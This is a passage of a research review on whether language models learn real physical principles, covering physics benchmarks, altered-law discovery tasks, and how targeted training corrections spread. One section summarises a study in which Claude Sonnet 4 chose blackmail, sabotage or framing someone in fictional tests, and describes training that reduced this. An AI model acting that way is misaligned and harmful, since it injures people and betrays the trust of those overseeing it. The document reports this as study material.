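Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ABench-Physics*, gave 15 models 100 moderately difficult problems, first with fixed numbers and then in three versions with different numbers. Every model did worse on the varied problems, by 22.5 percentage points on average:

| Model | Fixed numbers | Varied numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% | 51% | 28 |
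| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 75% | 53% | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 51% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often rely on superficial patterns. But a model got credit for a varied problem only if it solved all three versions, and this rule alone could produce most of the drop. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and has a 50% chance of solving each version of the others, whatever the numbers. It would score 75% on the fixed problems and about 56% on the varied ones (50% plus an eighth of the other 50%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53% on the varied problems is only slightly lower. The average accuracy on single versions would show whether new numbers made the problems harder, but the published results don't include it.

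They also report that models trained with reinforcement learning performed better with new numbers. The table gives little support for this, since o3, which was trained this way, had the largest drop.

These scores are for old models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Chandra and colleagues' research calculations, many of which changed the conditions of a published problem. This suggests that new numbers alone are no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models.

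### A known principle in an unfamiliar form

In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise physical concepts in drawings. Their benchmark, PHYSICO, covers 52 school-level concepts such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. For each question, the model gets three pairs of small coloured grids, each pair showing a before and an after, and picks which of four concepts they illustrate. One pair for gravity shows an apple falling from a tree.

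The models knew the concepts in words. GPT-4 picked the right one from a Wikipedia definition 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 97% of the time. On the main set of drawings, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and the leading models of the time were more than 40 points behind people. A second set used grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which annotators had matched to physical concepts:

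| | Main set | ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| o3-mini | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, shown images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, shown images | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The models probably misread some of the grids, which would explain part of the gap. To check this, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the shapes, colours and changes in 60 pairs, and it was right about 87% of the time. They take this as evidence that the format was not the problem. But each question has three pairs, and at that rate GPT-4o would read all three correctly only about 65% of the time. They also trained two small models on grids, which didn't help, but those models had been close to guessing from the start. The rest of the gap fits the idea that the models tested had learned the concepts mainly as descriptions in words.

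An unfamiliar problem can also show whether a model uses a principle to shorten its solution. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhySense*, had physicists write 380 problems that are easy for someone who sees the right principle and laborious otherwise. In one, resistors connect 25 points in a five-by-five square. A power supply keeps one corner at 0 volts, the opposite corner at *V* volts and a third corner at *V*/2. The square is symmetrical about the diagonal through the third corner, so every point on that diagonal must also be at *V*/2. A solver who doesn't use the symmetry has to find 22 unknown voltages.

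DeepSeek-R1 solved 9% of the problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning 28% and o4-mini 35%. The reasoning models used between 8,000 and 21,000 tokens per problem on average, while Xu and colleagues estimate that physicists use roughly 100. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models' counts include all their working, while physicists do some of theirs without writing it down.

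Hints that named the relevant principle raised accuracy by less than three points for each of these three models. In Jo's car-wash experiment, by contrast, telling the model to state the task corrected most of its answers. So on the PhySense problems, the models probably struggled mainly to apply the principle correctly. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick the points around a charged square plate where two components of the electric field are equal. It set up a double integral and chose two points, one of them wrong. By symmetry, seven of the listed points qualify.

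### Collisions that break the real law

*InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested multimodal models, which accept images and video as well as text, on computer-generated collisions, some of which contradicted real physics. Each model was given two or three example videos with questions and correct answers, then the first frame of a new video, and selected what would happen next. In one kind of scene, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and continues at the same speed instead of stopping. Matching scenes followed the ordinary laws.

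The figures below give accuracy in each kind of scene, with accuracy in the matching ordinary scene in brackets:

| Scene | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Object keeps its speed after hitting an equal one | 5% (74%) | 71% (92%) |
| Object speeds up along a wall after hitting it | 32% (93%) | 98% (99%) |
| Only red objects keep their speed | 7% (74%) | 16% (92%) |
| Large, light object bounces off a small, heavy one | 90% (59%) | 87% (97%) |

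GPT-4.1 Mini's results in the first three rows are what we would expect if it were recalling real physics. Gemini 2 Flash did much better in two of those rows, so Sreekumar and Boddeti overstate their findings when they conclude that the leading models failed in all but one of the seven kinds of scene.

Gemini could have copied its answers from the examples, so its successes don't show that it inferred a new law. The researchers tested for copying in 13 open models by replacing the example videos with frames from unrelated ones and leaving the text unchanged. In 87% of the combinations of model and scene, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These models were following the text and made little use of the collisions in the videos. Copying is less useful in the scene with red objects, because its examples include both objects that obey the real law and objects that don't. Gemini's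 accuracy on that scene was 16%.

### Finding an altered law by experiment

Some text-based tests give the model no worked examples, and it has to run experiments instead. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws to create 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. In a gravity task, the model chooses two masses and the distance between them, receives the resulting force, and has to find the formula. The force might depend on a different power of distance than it does in Newton's law. In harder tasks, the altered law is one part of a larger system.

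GPT-5 did best in the original tests, with the right formula in 75.9% of tasks overall and 40.3% in complex systems, according to a summary of *NewtonBench*. In November 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, published results for three newer, smaller models. The last column shows the effect of a program that made the model keep a record of its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the questions still open:

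| Model | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks | All tasks, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94% | 13% | 67% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86% | 4% | 47% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 7% | 38% | 53% |

A model that could only recall real laws would fail all of these tasks. Even these fairly small models found most of the simple altered laws, which is good evidence that they can infer a rule they have never seen. The record-keeping program added no physics, yet it raised every model's score, so some of the failures must have come from how the models handled evidence. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave models a tool for running code. The stronger models sometimes did worse with it because they stopped exploring early and settled for a merely adequate formula.

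NewtonBench specifies which quantities matter. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the model has to work this out itself. The benchmark simulates 22 worlds with unusual physics, including forces that change over time and particles that the model can't see. The model places test particles, receives slightly noisy records of their motion, and then submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass, it has to predict new motion with an error below 10% and score at least 0.9 out of 1 for the explanation. The strongest of 11 models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, so fitting the data was partly separate from understanding the world.

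Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more open test in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, without telling the models that there was a law to find. They put 12 current models in a simulated room of balls and boxes, where the models could push and throw things, build measuring devices and investigate whatever they liked. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law. In one scene, a force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten units of time.

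GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the ball started to move by itself in the red ball scene, Astra responded by postponing its planned test and measuring the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

The strict standard partly explains the zeros. A report had to identify the law, the objects it affected and the conditions under which it applied, and support every claim with recorded experiments. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Astra nearly always had sound evidence, but it often stopped after finding only part of the law. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

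### Strong belief, unclear instructions or poor experiments

A model may fail under an altered law because it has learned the real one well. If someone reports that a stone took 4 seconds to fall 20 metres, a physicist will suspect a timing error before doubting the law of gravity. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that gravity is ordinary, and each new result is ten times as likely under the altered law. After two results, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of ordinary gravity, so it is reasonable for the model to keep assuming it. After six, they are 100 to 1 against. A failure therefore counts against a model only if the model has had enough evidence to favour the altered law.

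The model may also have misunderstood the task. A person shown a few impossible collisions and asked to predict another could reasonably wonder whether to follow the examples or real physics.

Clear instructions can reduce this confusion. Wiemann and colleagues tell the model at the start that the laws may differ from ours, so its failures are harder to blame on it assuming ordinary physics. Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for laws, warned it that some might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Missing guidance explained some of the failures, but more than 70% of the guided runs still failed. The experiment changed the instructions and the clue together, so it can't show which helped.

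Another control would be to give the model the invented law and ask only for its consequences. If the model then answers correctly about the 4-kilogram stone, it can ignore real gravity when told to, and any failure in the experimental version must be a failure to discover the law.

Another approach is to pair each altered law with the real one and keep everything else the same. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, did this with 20 well-known laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. The figures below are average success rates for nine models that received the same four observations and had to find the exact formula:

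| Source of the law | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recent papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

The format and instructions were the same for both versions, so they can't explain the fall from 58.6% to zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to interference from familiar laws. But four observations are rarely enough to determine an invented law, though they are often enough to recognise a known one. The zero shows that the models had relied on recognising the original laws, but not that they ignored evidence against those laws.

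The tests in which models chose their own experiments are better evidence that familiarity with a law interferes. In these tests, the best model found 16.7% of the altered laws from recent papers but only 1.7% (one run in 60) of the altered well-known laws. If the only difficulty were finding an unknown formula, the two rates should have been closer, though the altered well-known laws may also have been harder to recover.

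SciGame can separate these explanations further. In one condition the model gets no observations, which measures what it would guess from prior knowledge. In another it gets both the real and the altered formula and only has to decide which one the data support. A model that chooses correctly but can't find the altered formula unaided can give up the real law but has trouble coming up with alternatives. For a similar reason, *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much background knowledge the model receives about each problem. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) introduces *SciLaws-Bench*, which also covers real and invented laws. Zhao and colleagues point out that it collects data and scores answers differently for real and invented laws, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

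Belief in the real law also can't explain why models fail in scenes that obey it. One such scene in InPhyRe is a collision between a large, light object and a small, heavy one, and the question states which has more mass. Almost all of the 13 open models still did considerably worse there than in the matching scene. Sreekumar and Boddeti think the models confused size with mass, which would be a mistake about ordinary physics.

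Another reason to include an ordinary case in tests of altered laws is that a model that reported a new law everywhere would look perceptive if every scene contained one. The car-wash question needs the gift-card errand for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues included a scene with normal physics, and their judge rejected 36% of the reports on it for claiming a false anomaly or for explaining normal physics without enough evidence. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. None of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this scene were rejected, so its discoveries elsewhere don't seem to come from a habit of reporting anomalies.

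Yu, Feng and colleagues looked for stubbornness by classifying Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's errors in NewtonBench. In about a quarter of the classified failures, the model kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. The hypothesis could be the real law or one of the model's own guesses, so attachment to real physics explains at most about a quarter of these failures. The model more often misread or invented experimental results.

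Models have the same trouble with experiments when the physics is ordinary. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) places seven models in 105 simulated scenes that follow the usual laws of mechanics. Each model has 26 tools for applying forces, measuring objects, moving them and letting time pass. It might have to find out which of several spheres is hollow by watching them roll, or measure a coefficient of friction. A formula alone is not enough, because the model first has to obtain the numbers.

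Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 66.7% with up to 20 rounds of experiments, but it scored only 29.5% with 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50% however many rounds it had. All seven models did worst, or nearly so, on problems that involve a single concept but need a series of measurements, each depending on the last. GPT-5.5 solved 37% of these, and the other six solved 25% or fewer. Every model did better on problems that needed equally long experiments but combined two or more concepts. Chan and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness was in experimental procedure more than in physics. In one case, a model had to tilt a slope until an object began to slide. It instead submitted the slope's existing angle as the answer, with three of its five rounds unused.

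## How far a targeted correction spreads

The tests described so far mostly examine models that a company has already trained, so an outsider has to guess what produced a right answer. A researcher who can train the model can investigate more directly by correcting one known failure and measuring what else changes.

### The experiment, with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher takes an open model that usually recommends walking to the car wash, and trains it on a few hundred car-wash questions with the answer "drive". The researcher tests it before and after on four sets of questions. All the figures here are invented:

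| Kind of question | Before | After | Change in points | Share of the trained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained car-wash questions | 20% | 95% | +75 | |
| Rewordings | 20% | 80% | +60 | 80% |
| New cases, such as the watch left at home | 25% | 40% | +15 | 20% |
| Gift-card errands, where the car can stay at home | 90% | 70% | −20 | |

The trained questions gained 75 points and the rewordings gained 60, so 80% of the gain carried over to rewordings, but only 20% carried over to new cases. The model also got worse at gift-card errands, because it now recommends driving on some trips that don't need the car. This correction would be mostly a patch, since a model that had learned the principle would have gained nearly as much on the new cases as on the trained questions and lost nothing on the gift-card errands.

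These percentages can be misleading. If the model had already solved 85% of the new cases before the training, a gain of 15 points would mean it now solved all of them. Extra training of any kind may also help a little, for example by making the model write out more of its reasoning. To measure that effect, the researcher should train a second copy on the same number of unrelated questions. If that copy gained 10 points on the new cases, the car-wash questions would account for only 5 of the 15.

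A developer could run this test after every round of the repair loop, at little extra cost.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The method comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019). Researchers had been building "challenge" datasets by making small changes to ordinary test questions that caused models to fail. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether such a failure came from the model or from gaps in its training data. They fine-tuned the model on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on both the original questions and new challenge questions.

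If the model now does well on both, they conclude that its original training data lacked variety. In one challenge, models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the second sentence ended with the pointless phrase "and true is true". After training on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, one model recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost.

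If neither score changes, they conclude that the model itself has a weakness that a little exposure can't fix. Training on misspelled words changed neither score, even for a version of the model that could read individual letters. If the score on the original questions falls, the two datasets conflict in some way. For example, training on 100 examples from a challenge about quantities completely fixed one model's accuracy on the challenge but made it worse at the original questions. The model probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples. About 35% of the challenge questions contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same answer, so a model could score above 80% with a few simple rules.

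Liu and colleagues trained and tested each model on examples from the same challenge, so a model could succeed by learning to ignore "and true is true" without getting better at comparing sentences. Its recovery would show that the failure was easy to correct, but not that the correction would help with a different kind of distraction.

Similar problems appeared in later uses of inoculation. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training on 100 to 300 altered examples about tables improved accuracy on other altered examples but reduced it on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the possibility that inoculated models overfit to quirks of the challenge set.

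A correction can also spread to cases where it doesn't belong. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, give the example of a model that doesn't know "the tacos were the bomb" is praise. Training it on many such reviews may teach it that "bomb" is always positive, even in a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant. They instead wrote the correction as a rule with a condition. One part of the system estimated whether the condition applied, and another worked out how the answer should change.

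On made-up restaurant reviews, this system applied every rule correctly and left every other answer unchanged. Adding the rule to the prompt instead gave the right answer in 69% of the cases the rule covered, but changed the answer in 36% of the cases it didn't. Separating the two decisions worked much less well when the reasoning was harder. On questions about relationships between people, the system was right only 47% of the time when the rule applied.

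### Block towers

The closest physical experiments use towers of blocks and vision language models, which accept images as well as text. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, trained two small models on 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each paired with the correct answer. Some versions learned to judge whether a tower would fall. Others learned to judge whether any other block in a pyramid would fall if its one red block were not there.

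The untrained models performed close to chance. After training on towers of two to four blocks, they judged new towers of those sizes correctly 68–83% of the time, compared with 62–71% for people. The training partly carried over to towers of five to seven blocks, where the trained models still did better than the untrained ones but became less accurate as the towers got taller.

The training carried over much less to photographs of real wooden towers. After training on towers of two to four blocks, the larger model did better than chance only on real towers of four blocks. No model trained on one type of question did well on the other. This is surprising for the pyramid models, since working out what happens without the red block requires judging whether the remaining blocks are stable.

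Models trained on a mix of the two types of question could answer both, and they also did somewhat better on the photographs. A model trained on people's judgements did better on the photographs than the model trained on the correct answers, even though those judgements were right only 63.5% of the time. Training on the correct answers may have taught the model to use details of the computer graphics that people ignore. There were only 100 photographs, so the comparisons between tower sizes are rough.

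In a follow-up, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, asked whether a model would learn more general physics by trying things out, as children do. They trained one set of models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on where the model put a block. They trained another set to imitate the best moves. Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model close to a perfect score on whatever task it had trained on. The scores on other tasks were much lower:

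| Trained to | Tested on | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Centre the top block | Centring a block on the floor | −0.2 | −0.3 | 20 |
| Move a floor block sideways and up | Moving it sideways only | 5.4 | 19.3 | 20 |
| Move a floor block sideways | Moving it sideways and up | 3.7 | −5.0 | 20 |

Centring a block on the floor differs from centring the top block mainly in how far the block has to move, so the second row is good evidence of a narrow skill. The last two rows are weaker evidence about physics. The imitation-trained model's score of −5 was the penalty for an unreadable answer, so the model never produced an answer in the required form. It had presumably learned to give one number, while the new task required two. In the third row, the score for reinforcement learning rises from 5.4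 to 12.8 if we count only answers in the required form.

Learning to centre the top block transferred somewhat to judging whether a tower was stable, which depends on the same distance. The imitation-trained model judged 62% of towers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For reinforcement learning, the paper gives both 79% and 62%. On the 100 real photographs, the best model reached 60%. With so few pictures, that is barely distinguishable from guessing.

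Accuracy may not reveal everything a model has learned. When the researchers trained an older model to centre the top block and then gave it a little training on judging stability, it learned the second task faster than an untrained copy. The first task had therefore taught it something useful that it could not yet apply. Simple probes could also read a tower's stability from the models' internal activity, even before training. This is weaker evidence of unused knowledge, because a few pixels near the middle of each picture were enough to determine the answer.

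These were small models with compressed parameters, and the researchers trained only small add-on components. They trained most models on a single task, and training on two tasks in sequence didn't help with a third that combined their features. The failures may also involve vision as much as physics, since a model has to locate the blocks before it can reason about them. Sreekumar and Boddeti's experiment on simulated collisions has the same difficulty. When they trained their smallest model on the collisions, it improved on every kind of scene except the one in which only red objects kept their speed. The model apparently learned a new outcome more easily than the condition for when it applied.

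### From a simulator to Olympiad problems

The evidence for transfer is better for text problems, which avoid the difficulty with vision. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used a physics engine to generate scenes with pulleys, slopes, collisions and orbits. A program turned each simulation into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning on up to about 6,400 of these questions, rewarding any answer within 5% of the simulated value.

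The researchers tested the models on 512 textbook problems and 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, none of which came from the simulator. Accuracy rose on both:

| Model | Simulator questions | Textbook problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 31.9% → 39.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 44.5% → 46.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
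| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 49.3% → 51.7% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 50.6% → 53.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 53.9% → 59.0% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the gain on Olympiad problems was about 42% of the gain on simulator questions, the kind used in training, and the gain on textbook problems was 25% of it. For Qwen3-30B, the Olympiad gain was larger than the simulator gain. That is hard to interpret as transfer alone, and it suggests that the training also improved something more general than mechanics.

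Other results suggest that part of the improvement was not specific to physics. After the simulator training, Qwen2.5-32B improved by 4.4 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B's answers became longer as its accuracy rose, so it may have learned to do more working. The researchers also trained the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead of physics. Its Olympiad score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%, compared with 13.2% after the simulator training, so mathematics training alone produced more than half of the gain. The remaining difference of about three points corresponds to two or three Olympiad problems.

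Some of the transfer seems to involve physical principles. In one problem, a rocket leaves a planet near a star, a situation the simulator did not cover. Qwen2.5-32B failed this problem in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards. The researchers chose the problem as an illustration, so it shows that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens.

The smallest model's Olympiad score rose to 13.2% when the researchers filtered its training questions, but only to 7.1% when they didn't. The filter removed questions that a model could answer correctly despite misunderstanding the scene. For example, if a block slides on a wedge that can also move, a model that treats the two as a single object will still get some answers right. To find such questions, the researchers simulated each scene again with one object removed or one joint fixed in place, and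 discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This removed about 15% of the questions.

The choice of what to reward in training may also matter. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) trained models on a single collection of physics problems, using a checker. They scored 15.2% on a harder collection, compared with 6.2% for models rewarded only for final answers. On a collection from a different source, their lead over the best alternative was smaller, at 10.5% against 8.7%. They also scored 10 points higher on a mathematics competition, so again not all of the benefit was specific to physics.

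All this training covered wide families of problems, so the results show what models can learn from a varied set of questions, but little about the effect of a correction based on a single failure.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate solutions from stronger models. Its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9% after training on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. This fits the popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which contrasts supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) with reinforcement learning.

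The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, a model had to combine four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In another task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The figures are success rates for the card game and the accuracy of single steps for navigation, all under the new rule:

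| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be a loss of navigational skill. Training had probably made the model answer with compass directions even when the task no longer accepted them. That is a serious failure to follow instructions, but it is different from failing to learn to navigate. Reinforcement learning improved results on the card game by only three or four points, and Chu and colleagues first had to give the model some worked examples so that it would answer in a usable form.

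Later work suggests that much of the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning came from the training examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. When the training prompts varied, what models learned by imitation carried over to new instructions. When the examples also included worked reasoning, it carried over to harder problems, and imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and that another well-known comparison used only brief training.

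Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that comparisons of reinforcement learning and imitation usually give reinforcement learning more data. In their setup, reinforcement learning produced eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one solution per problem did worse. When they gave imitation the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, it did about as well. With the best mixture of sources, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

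Larger sets of solutions contained more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and Hou and colleagues found that these methods helped with the new tasks. If the same is true of errands, a model might learn more from a hundred different explanations of why the car has to be there than from one explanation repeated a hundred times.

Their result is weaker evidence for imitation than it seems, because 90% of the best mixture consisted of attempts by the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation mostly passed on what reinforcement learning had produced. Answer format also affects the comparison. MMLU-Pro, one of the tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. Some of the imitation-trained models scored about 1%, which suggests that the grading program often could not read their answers.

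The debate over which training method generalizes better remains open. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence on both sides. It also notes that some methods seemed to beat the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning only because of software bugs, and that the usual sequence performed best once researchers fixed them. In physics, reinforcement learning clearly did better in Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiment but had no consistent advantage with block towers. The training method is therefore a poor guide to whether a corrected answer will carry over to other problems, and the variety of the training examples is a better one.

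### What changes inside the model

A correction could spread poorly because it only suppresses the old behaviour in familiar situations, without removing it. The best-known evidence comes from work on offensive language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, produce less toxic text. They found that the training bypassed what the model had learned in pretraining without removing it, and that a simple adjustment brought the toxic text back.

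A rival account, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), analyses four models and argues that weaker activity in a few "toxic" neurons can't fully explain the drop in toxicity. The accounts differ on where in the network the change happens.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, combined a look inside the model with something very close to the experiment at the start of this section. Language models often change a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta and colleagues trained two models to ignore such hints, using four different methods and 1,213 questions, with the hint always placed before the question. Then they changed the hint:

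- With new wordings in the same part of the prompt, the correction worked about as well as with the trained ones.
- With other kinds of misleading cue, such as a planted earlier answer, it worked less well.
- With the hint at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the original effect on either model.
- With a hint that was correct, the models ignored it about as often as they ignored a wrong one.

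The correction spread easily to rewordings and poorly to new positions. It also spread to correct hints, where it did harm, so it lacked what Li and colleagues, in their tests on errands, call selectivity. But the training did little to encourage selectivity, because about 80% of the training hints were wrong and a model could satisfy the objective by ignoring all of them. When the researchers changed one method to take account of whether a hint was correct, the correction mostly just became weaker.

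Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of components that carry a hint's influence to the model's answer. After training, resetting these components to their values without a hint corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random components corrected at most 12%. So most of the remaining errors still came through the same route in the network. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that this route already exists after pretraining, and that training a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no hints in them, was enough to make it give in to hints in a chat. Training can therefore change a behaviour that never appears in the training data, which is another reason to include a control copy trained on unrelated questions.

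A correction can also suppress too much. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model to write recipes without five banned ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90%, but the model's score on a test of its third-person knowledge fell from 93% to 36% after imitation, and to 14% after reinforcement learning. The reward penalised any mention of the ingredients, so the model learned to avoid the words rather than to follow a rule about its own recipes.

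A corrected car-wash answer could have either fault. Physical corrections might not behave this way, though, because they sometimes require new knowledge, whereas ignoring a hint or avoiding a word does not.

### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compares narrow and broad corrections in detail. It concerns the ethical conduct of AI systems, not physics, so it is relevant here only as evidence about how training transfers. In some fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it took that chance 22% of the time on average. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this rate.

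They began with about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and resisted it, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new responses to the same kind of situation in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets, so the difference came from the discussion of its reasons. With about three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

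However, training on situations like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. It would have raised the score on the developers' own test without improving the model much, and it would have made the test less useful for finding problems.

In another set of examples, quite unlike the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice but could not act itself. Training on these examples worked as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better in an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

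The advice examples differed from the others in both the situation and the way the responses were written, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the wider improvement. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Ethical conduct may also transfer differently from physics, since a model can apply a general attitude, such as honesty, without working out how objects behave.

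A physical version of this comparison would be easy to set up with four copies of one model. One copy would train on car-wash questions with the answer "drive", and another on the same questions with both the answer and the reason, which is that the car has to be there. The other two would train on errands with many different objects, one with reasons and one without. Testing all four on the watch and gift-card questions would show whether reasons, variety or both made the correction spread.

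## Whether a network trained on motion finds the law behind it

Simulated planets offer a cleaner test of whether a network has learned a general principle than chat assistants do. Researchers generate all the training data, and every planet obeys one known law, so they can compare what a network has learned with that law.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies:

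F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The planet's own mass cancels out, so it accelerates towards the star at GM/r², where M is the star's mass.

With this law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. They show how the planet was moving, and gravity bends that motion slightly:

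next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose the star is at (0, 0), GM is 1, and the planet moves in a circle of radius 1. The time step is 0.2, the previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and the current one is (1, 0). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which is correct to three decimal places.

Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately in the 17th century, before Newton published the law of gravitation. He had found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. A network could do the same by fitting an ellipse to the positions so far and continuing along it. In the example, it would continue round the circle and also predict (0.980, 0.199).

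The two methods would give different answers only if something changed. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, the planet would drift outwards to about (0.990, 0.199) after one step. A network that continued the old circle would still predict (0.980, 0.199), while one that calculated forces could allow for the smaller mass.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which method a network learns. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Compared with a forecast that the planet stays where it is, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times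 smaller 100 steps ahead.

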